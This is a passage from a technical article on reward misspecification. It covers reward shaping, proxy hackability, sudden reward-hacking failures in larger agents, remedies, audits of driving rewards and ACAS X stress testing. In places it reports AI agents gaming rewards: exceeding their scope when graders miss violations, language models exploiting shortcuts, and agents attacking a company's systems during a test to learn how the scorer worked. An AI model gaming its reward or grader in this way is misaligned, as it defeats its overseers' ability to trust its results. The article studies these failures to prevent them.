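| Ask first | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Carry on without permission | 0.9 | −2.1 | 0.6 |

If an agent is rewarded only for finishing a task, stopping gets the same reward as failing, just as "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer under accuracy-only grading. A penalty for violations corrects this only if the grader usually detects them. If it detects one in ten, the penalty must exceed 5.5 for asking to be the better choice.

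A much larger penalty causes the opposite problem. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of tasks that the agent completes within its scope. At a penalty of 20, those false alarms subtract an average of 1 point per task, as much as finishing earns. The agent then scores best by stopping even when it has permission to act, which its users would call laziness. As with collision alerts, only better detection reduces both problems.

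The agent also needs someone to answer its questions during training. Otherwise, asking earns no more than stopping, whatever the penalty for exceeding the scope. Even with answers, penalties for wrong actions may not be enough to teach the agent to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* included unfamiliar tasks in which the user could have meant more than one contact, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. Its conclusion agrees with earlier work in which models had to see examples of good clarifying questions before they asked their own.

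## How optimisers exploit errors in a reward

If a grader misses nine in ten violations, an agent can score best by exceeding its scope, and training will push it to do so. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designer did not want.

The error in the reward can be very small. Suppose a planner generates random plans, scores each one and carries out the plan with the highest score. Nearly all the plans have a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the reward measures exactly. But one plan in 10,000 is faulty, with a true value of −10 and a score of 2. Averaged over all plans, the reward is too high by only 0.0012. How much harm this does depends on how many plans the planner compares:

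| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a faulty plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.09 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −5.95 |

The reward is the same in every row. A longer search finds better plans at first, but it is also more likely to come across a faulty plan that the reward scores too highly, which then outscores everything else. An error in the opposite direction would do almost no damage. If the reward gave one good plan in 10,000 a score of −10, the planner would choose another good plan.

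### A bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

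Suppose the bicycle earned one point for each metre it moved closer to the goal and lost none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes it about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres further away, so it earns 60 points for no progress. If the goal is a kilometre away, 17 laps earn more than riding there.

The points for approaching were a *shaping reward*, which guides learning and does not measure a desired outcome. Subtracting a point for every metre ridden away would bring the total for a lap to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

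F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop from A through B and C back to A earns

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a loop of any length adds nothing. With discounting, a single loop may not sum to exactly zero, but the potentials of all the intermediate states still cancel. Over n steps, the extra reward totals

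γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks towards zero if the task continues indefinitely. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of added reward on transitions guarantees this.

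The same guarantee means that shaping cannot fix a reward under which doing nothing is optimal. Suppose a car is parked 100 metres from its destination, Φ is minus the distance, and γ = 0.99. Each step of standing still adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 to the reward, for a discounted total of 100 if the car never moves. Driving to the destination also adds a discounted total of 100, so if staying parked was optimal before shaping, it still is. Shaping can help the car learn, though, because a step that brings it one metre closer adds 1.99 immediately, compared with 1 for waiting.

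The ideal potential is the negative of the cost-to-go. The best action in every state would then score 0 and every worse action less than 0, so the learner would only have to look one step ahead. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the designer would have to solve the problem first to know this potential. A rough estimate is often available. In one grid world that Klassen describes, each step costs 1 and an attempted move makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so a state eight squares from the goal is about 10 steps away and gets a potential of −10.

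According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee of potential-based ones.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Shaping preserves the task reward, including any errors in it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when a designer can safely optimise a proxy in place of the true reward. They define two reward functions as *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

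J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and changing to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the score on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
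| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The proxy in the first row leaves out the kitchen and is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5 scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

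Skalse and colleagues prove that if the designer considers all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the surfaces of two rewards meet at an angle, a small change of policy near the crossing can raise one reward and lower the other.

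Considering only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't rule out hacking, because small changes of policy are still possible within those sets. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

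The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example with 1,000 encounters, suppose the true weight of an alert is 0.05 conflicts but the designer writes 0.07. Never alerting has a cost of 14 at either weight, while a policy with 200 alerts and 2 conflicts has a cost of 12 at the true weight and 16 at the written one. The two cost functions are therefore hackable, because they rank these policies in opposite orders. Yet the same policy, with 50 alerts and 5 conflicts, is optimal under both, so the mistake does no harm if the optimiser reaches it.

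*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy is never to alert, the mistake in the alert weight would not count as reward hacking, because the optimised system's true cost is 7.5, compared with 14 for the base policy.

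### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In an early systematic experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators. Some gave a term the wrong weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

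| Simulator | Error in the reward | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty on acceleration too low | No |
| Road traffic | Penalty on lane changes too low | Yes, suddenly |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid policy | Weight on health too low | No |
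| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (video game) | Weight on smooth movement too low | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes, gradually |

The clearest failure involved a car joining a motorway from a slip road. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road permanently. Suppose merging would slow 20 motorway cars from 30 to 28 m/s, and the merging car would also travel at 28 m/s, making the average speed 28 m/s. If the merging car stops instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 m/s, so a reward for average speed favours stopping even though one car never arrives.

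Some Riverraid agents also exploited inaction. They were rewarded for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and they found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running.

Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely left the proxy about the same but reduced the true reward.

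Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked and found it positive in most cases, even where hacking occurred. The correlation is measured only on situations a policy already visits, and a better optimiser may visit others.

Two of the five failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The larger Covid policy imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it lost points for political cost. The larger glucose policy reduced patients' health risk but spent more on extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, than it saved on emergency visits, at $1,350 each. A patient whose insurance covers the insulin might prefer that policy. The traffic failures are stronger evidence because a car that never merges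 is useless to its passengers.

### Reward hacking in language models

Language models can also exploit faulty rewards. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical problems where they could earn reward by a shortcut. The direction in which training changed the parameters shifted much more in runs where models used the shortcut than in runs where they didn't.

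A model that learns to hack its reward doesn't necessarily become harmful in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned several hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers.

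### Limiting the search

One remedy is to stop optimising before the agent finds the errors. In the planning example, the planner does best when it compares about 30 plans, which gives an average true value of 0.93. A correct reward would allow a value close to 1, so stopping early still falls about 0.07 short.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. The designer needs to measure the true value separately, but that measurement can miss rare failures, just as a short road test can miss rare collisions. The sudden failures that Pan and colleagues found are especially hard to anticipate because earlier trends give little warning.

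Designers can also penalise the distance between the new policy and one they trust. The agent then maximises

expected score − β × (distance from the trusted policy)

For a common measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy takes the trusted policy's probability of each plan, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the trusted policy picks plans at random, with an average true value of 0.50, the results in the planning example are:

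| Penalty weight β | Chance of a faulty plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 96% | −9.5 |

A strong penalty gives up much of the possible improvement, and a weak one fails abruptly. Stopping early works better here because its results depend only on how often faulty plans occur. The penalty's results also depend on how high those plans score, and a faulty plan scores twice as high as the best non-faulty one. A strong penalty would give up less improvement if the trusted policy were better.

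Distance is also an imperfect sign of harm. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. A perfect detector would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 100% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. The detectors scored 74% to 89% on one traffic task, but each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and one scored 45% on the Covid task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough. The experiments tested detection rather than training, but a training penalty based on the same distances would also penalise some harmless improvements and miss some harmful changes.

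Deng and colleagues instead limit the direction of training by keeping only the part of each parameter update that lies along directions found in a clean run. This delayed the models' use of shortcuts and preserved more of their performance on the task. However, the designer needs a clean reference run first, and must still decide when to stop training because the shortcuts are only delayed.

### Using several rewards and repairing them

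Instead of limiting the search, a designer can try to reduce the errors it might find by scoring each plan with several candidate rewards and using the lowest score, much like the worst-case planning in inverse reward design. Suppose two rewards each overrate one plan in 10,000, and their errors are independent. Then only one plan in 100 million is overrated by both, and the chance of choosing a faulty plan out of 10,000 falls from 63% to 0.01%. But if half of the errors are shared, perhaps because both designers forgot the same hazard, the chance is 39%.

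Taking the lowest score can also make the controller too cautious, like the robot that would go around a pot of gold. Pan and colleagues suggest that training against a range of rewards might prevent sudden failures, but they did not test this.

Patching the reward after a failure is the most direct remedy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* discusses a game-playing agent that went round in circles. Skalse and colleagues describe it as a boat that collected bonus items and ignored the race course. OpenAI suggests that a little human feedback might have prevented this. It also suggests inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warns that this inference could be wrong too.

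A patch removes only the errors that somebody has found. If it corrects nine tenths of the faulty plans in the planning example, one plan in 100,000 is still faulty. A planner that compares 10,000 plans then chooses a faulty one 10% of the time instead of 63%, but a planner that compares 100,000 chooses a faulty one 63% of the time. On a public road, people may find an error only after someone has been hurt.

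*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that is optimal for a reward repaired by its method earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy performs poorly. For example, if the reference policy keeps a car parked, the repaired reward could still produce a car that never moves.

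Skalse and colleagues think rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

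## Testing a cost function

A bad policy can come from a faulty reward or a poor optimiser, and watching the policy doesn't show which. A designer can test the reward separately, before training anything. The reward gives a score to any trip, even a hypothetical one, so the designer can compare those scores with judgements that almost everybody shares.

Suppose one taxi service drops every passenger halfway to the destination, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the share of the route covered averages 0.5 for both services. Knox and colleagues, who devised this example, would much prefer the second service for their own commutes. The reward is therefore a poor measure of progress, whatever algorithm optimises it.

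### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for automated driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for behaviour instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping |
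| Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | Driving outscores parking at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Trained policies share a bad habit that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing terms | An outcome that matters has no term | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
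| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked good | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a fault. Failing any of the other three is a warning. The count of missing terms is subjective because it depends on the researchers' list of what matters in driving.

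Eight of the ten closely studied publications used shaping rewards, and none of the eight offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. The shaping rewards included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane and for changing lanes, and a bonus for overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

A designer can test for a loophole by scoring a trip that contains the bad habit and an edited copy without it. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the habit. Knox and colleagues found only one case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track. Its reward favoured the middle even where another line was faster.

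The preference check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. CARLA's original reward gives the parked car 0 and the crashed car 501, because the crashed car earned a point for each of the 500 metres it drove. The penalty for wrecking the car completely was reportedly 0.00002 points, equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The survey is several years old, but a reward described earlier, which Zhang, Liniger and colleagues published in 2021, has the same fault. A car that drives perfectly for a minute earns 600 points and loses 7 if it then crashes at 6 m/s. Without discounting, the crashed car finishes 593 points ahead of a car parked on a clear road.

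### The crash rate at which parking becomes better

A reward that ranks a crash below parking can still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer looks for the crash probability q at which driving and parking have the same expected score. If S is the score for a successful trip, P for staying parked and C for a crash, then

(1 − q)·S + q·C = P, so q = (S − P) / (S − C)

Suppose a completed trip scores S = 10, parking scores P = 0 and a crash scores C = −100. The break-even crash rate q is then 10/110, so driving scores better than parking on average as long as fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. To lower that limit to one trip in 10,000 with S and P unchanged, the designer needs S − C = 100,000, which means a crash penalty of 99,990.

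The score for doing nothing also affects the limit. In the first case, adding a penalty of 5 for never leaving raises the limit from one trip in 11 to about one in seven, even with the same crash penalty.

Knox and colleagues converted these limits into distances, counting each crashed trip as half a trip. If trips are 10 km long, one crash in 11 trips is one crash per 105 km. The table shows their estimates for the two rewards that passed the preference check. One is from LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, and the other trains a car to cross junctions.

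| Reward | Success | Parked | Crash halfway | Crash rate at indifference | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | −31.4 | −120 | −2,342 | 3.8% | 1.02 km |
| Junction crossing | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |

(The article prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its crash rate agrees with −2,342, the value that follows from the reward's definition.)

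A time limit can change how much crash risk a reward function tolerates, even when it seems to be only a computing convenience. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second up to a limit of 120 seconds, for a score of −120. Knox and colleagues treat that limit as the end of the trip, though the original method did not. If the limit were 240 seconds, parking would score −240 and the tolerated crash rate would rise from 3.8% to 9%.

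None of the nine rewards would require a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The researchers estimated that such a driver crashes about once every 2,000 km, by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Under even the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive's, driving scores higher than not driving at 2,000 times that crash rate. The comparison is crude, since LeTS-Drive's trips were 40 metres long and human crash rates cover every kind of road, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

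Training may still have to start with a lower crash penalty, but Knox and colleagues would keep that temporary value separate from the true reward.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement. The indifference point compares driving only with parking, so a reward with the correct indifference point could still penalize unnecessary braking too much or too little. The indifference point is also an upper limit on risk, and a well-trained car should stay far below it.

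### What trial and error does to a reward

Designers who adjust a reward until training works may be fitting it to the training method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer's reward has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

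The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gave a correlation of 0.11.

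The discount factor result partly reflects a change of objective, because discounting alters how much future rewards count. The learning rate doesn't change the objective, so the low correlation found for the learning rate is better evidence that a reward's success depends on how the agent learns.

They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward produced a total true score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as expected after picking an extreme case, but remained large.

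Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward, choose an algorithm and train the best agent they could. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried four rewards on average. Although the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, 97% of the participants added shaping.

When food and water were close together, 83% of the final rewards had an optimal policy that solved the task. This fell to 47% when they were as far apart as possible, so a designer who tested only the easy layout would have missed many of the errors.

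Most of these errors came from ranking the four conditions by how good they seemed, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. With these rewards, the optimal agent stays at the water and drinks forever, even though their order looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away and the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way there, it earns 2.7 points on the walk and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. The trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for staying at the water. The participant had scored each condition separately and overlooked how long the agent would spend in it.

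Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward by the study's definition. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

The 68% may overstate the problem. A discarded reward only had to beat the final one with one of three standard algorithms, by a margin equal to four steps per 200-step game, so some cases may be due to chance. The study also covers a single game whose true score is known, while in driving the true score is rarely known. The study mainly recommends that designers write down one reward that defines the task and keep it separate from any version they adjust to help an algorithm learn. This recommendation doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

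### Varying the weights

In a *sensitivity sweep*, the designer changes a weight in steps, computes the best policy at each value and records how its behaviour changes. The system operating characteristic curve for collision alerts is one example. In the earlier case of 1,000 encounters, every alert cost from 0.02 to 0.1 gives the same policy, with 50 alerts and 5 conflicts, so it makes no difference whether the designer chooses 0.03 or 0.09. Raising the cost from 0.09 to 0.11, however, increases the number of conflicts from 5 to 9.

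The designer can't compare the policies in a sweep by their total cost, because each policy minimises a different cost function. The designer has to judge them all on the same outcomes, preferably including some that have no term in the cost function. The ACAS X team did this when it counted reversals and crossings and inspected individual encounters.

Reporting the optimised score alongside the outside measures helps to locate a fault. If a policy scores well on its reward but badly on the other measures, the reward is probably wrong. If it scores badly on both, the optimiser may have failed. Most of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping left out the optimised score, so readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or the training.

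A designer can also vary all the weights together. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) describes a program that searches over all the costs in an early published design of ACAS X. The user sets a target for each measure, which is the worst result they would accept. The program first finds the best logic for each measure alone, then repeatedly picks new weights to explore the largest remaining gap on the Pareto front where a logic could still meet the targets. In one search with two measures, the ninth logic was the first to meet the targets, and the next ten also met them.

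They also found that weights are tied to the model the designer chose them in. When they kept the original costs but computed the table on a finer grid, the new logic alerted much less often and had more near-collisions. Its total expected cost had fallen, so the optimisation had worked correctly, but the same costs produced a different compromise on the finer grid.

They then searched for weights that would beat the original logic on every measure, using a grid twice as fine as the original, and retested the result on a finer one:

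| Per 10,000 encounters on a collision course | Near-collisions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Original logic, search grid | 4.85 | 6,310 |
| New logic, search grid | 4.19 | 6,306 |
| Original logic, finer grid | 2.90 | 6,245 |
| New logic, finer grid | 2.31 | 6,308 |

On the search grid, the new logic is better on both measures, so it appears better at any weights. On the finer grid, it has 0.58 fewer near-collisions but 63 more alerts, or about 108 extra alerts for each near-collision prevented, so whether it is better depends on the weights. Under the original costs, 100 alerts are equal to one near-collision, which makes the new logic slightly worse on these two measures alone.

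### Searching for the most likely failure

Random simulation is an inefficient way to study rare failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) reports that ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.0028 in 1.5 million simulated encounters, compared with 0.008 for TCAS. Near-collisions are then so rare that engineers would need a very large number of runs to collect enough of them to study.

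*Adaptive stress testing* searches for them instead. The search controls the random events in the simulator, such as a pilot's turns and climbs, and works as follows:

1. A model of US air traffic supplies a starting situation.
2. For each second of the encounter, the search picks a random seed, which determines what the pilots do next when they aren't following an advisory.
3. The simulator runs ACAS X, then returns the probability of that step and whether a near-collision has occurred.
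4. The search scores the whole path and tries new seeds, concentrating on the branches that have scored best.

The score of a path is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T − (a penalty if there is no near-collision)

where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of the steps. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in a near-collision, the likeliest scores highest. The penalty grows with the distance by which the aircraft miss each other, which tells the search when it is getting close.

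The search found a near-collision in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it examined and 25% of those with three aircraft. It found many more near-collisions than random sampling did in the same computing time. The search steers each encounter towards a near-collision, so these percentages are not accident rates.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a climb advisory sent the lower aircraft back towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow. The development team already knew of that fault and was working on it.

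A near-collision that no system could prevent says little about the choice between ACAS X and TCAS. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore run two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system. The search scores highest when ACAS X fails and TCAS does not:

(R if ACAS X fails, otherwise −d₁) − (R if TCAS fails, otherwise −d₂) + log-probabilities

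Here R is a fixed bonus, and d₁ and d₂ are the closest distances between the aircraft in the two simulations.

The search covered 2,700 encounters, used three hours of processor time on each, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained near-collisions, from only ten starting situations. In one, both aircraft were closing vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised the pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS in the same situation, there was no advisory and the aircraft passed safely, so this was a conflict induced by ACAS X.

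In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. Waiting reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or turning fast. The designer still has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, and can't do so from the search results, because the search covered only cases where ACAS X did worse than TCAS and doesn't show how often it does better.

The search also has its own reward function, with its own loopholes. The search tended to produce pilots who accelerated hard against the advice, a failure the ACAS X team already knew about. The researchers added a penalty to exclude such paths, which made the results more useful but left one known kind of failure out of the 28 cases. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because it may have stopped too soon.

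### Formal analysis of ACAS X

Formal methods check every case in a mathematical model, not just a sample of cases. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated the probability of a near-collision from every starting state in their model. The highest was 6.9 in 10,000. If pilots always responded immediately, it fell to 2.3 in 100 million, so slow responses accounted for nearly all of the risk.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found a likely loophole in the costs. The logic sometimes cancelled a climb advisory and issued a descend advisory a second later. In the 2011 costs, a direct reversal had a cost of 0.01. Cancelling the advisory gave a reward of 0.0001 and a new alert had a cost of 0.01, so the two-step route had a slightly lower total cost of 0.0099. A pilot would be unlikely to find it less confusing than a direct reversal. The researchers suggest this only as a possible explanation,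 but a designer could find the inconsistency by adding up the costs of the two sequences.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a later version with a different method. They worked out the region in which each advisory is safe. An advisory is safe if following it never leads to a near-collision. A theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, confirmed these regions. The researchers then compared them with the advisory at every point in the ACAS X table:

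| | Number of points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 648,591,384,375 | 100% |
| Safe, or no advisory would have been safe | 633,430,949,641 | 97.7% |
| Unsafe, although a safe advisory existed | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |

These figures assume that the pilot takes three seconds to respond. With an immediate response, the unsafe share was 2.4%.

In one unsafe case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they would pass each other after about 22 seconds. If ACAS X had done nothing, the climbing aircraft would by then have been about 1,000 feet above the other. Instead, ACAS X issued an instruction not to climb. The aircraft took six seconds to level off and gained about 155 feet in that time. The other aircraft descended 1,100 feet before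 they passed, which left them 67 feet apart vertically.

The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the development team began to improve. Raising the cost of a near-collision would not have reliably fixed the problem, because the system was mispredicting which action would lead to one.

In another case, ACAS X gave no advisory although the other aircraft was 1,000 feet overhead, 150 feet away horizontally and descending. If the pilot then happened to start climbing, even an order to descend given one second later would not prevent a near-collision. The predicted vertical separation was 99.84 feet, just under the 100-foot limit for a near-collision, so some counterexamples are very marginal.

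The 2.3% is a share of table entries, some of which represent situations that almost never occur. A counterexample may not end in a near-collision, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it. A safe entry does not guarantee safety in flight, because the analysis assumes perfect measurements and straight paths, and it leaves out the costs that ACAS X adds during flight and the points between table entries.

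Jeannin and colleagues consider feeding the safe regions back into the cost function by giving unsafe advisories a prohibitive cost, but they don't say how large that cost should be. A safety filter could instead replace unsafe advisories after the optimisation, which avoids having to choose that cost.

### Comparing weights with what people accept

A controller can pass every simulation even if its weights don't match the trade-offs people accept. Stress tests and proofs show when ACAS X fails to keep aircraft apart, but they can't show whether 283 alerts are as bad as one near-collision. The proofs would be the same if pilots thought the right number was 50 or 1,000.

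Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which makes the weights easier to compare with decisions people have already made. US government agencies use a *value of statistical life*, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020.

Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points and is worth $20 to the passenger, so one point is worth $2. The crash penalty of 99,990 points is then equivalent to about $200,000. That might be reasonable for an average crash, but a death valued at $11.6 million would need a penalty of 5.8 million points. With that penalty, driving scores better than parking as long as fewer than one trip in 580,000 kills someone. People may still reject such a risk, especially if it falls on pedestrians who gain nothing from the trip. Converting points to dollars lets people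 outside the design team dispute the weight, though it doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

Rewards learned from people's choices need the same scrutiny. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training leads the policy into situations that the data did not cover. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error limits how much worse the policy can be, but in practice it is hard to know how low the error must be.

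Some recent methods test a reward against known weights, as in the user study for *CRED* (2026), or against a reference policy, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). When the true weights are unknown and no trusted policy exists, designers can still apply most of the eight checks to a learned reward, because they can compare its score for a crash with its score for staying parked without knowing where the reward came from.
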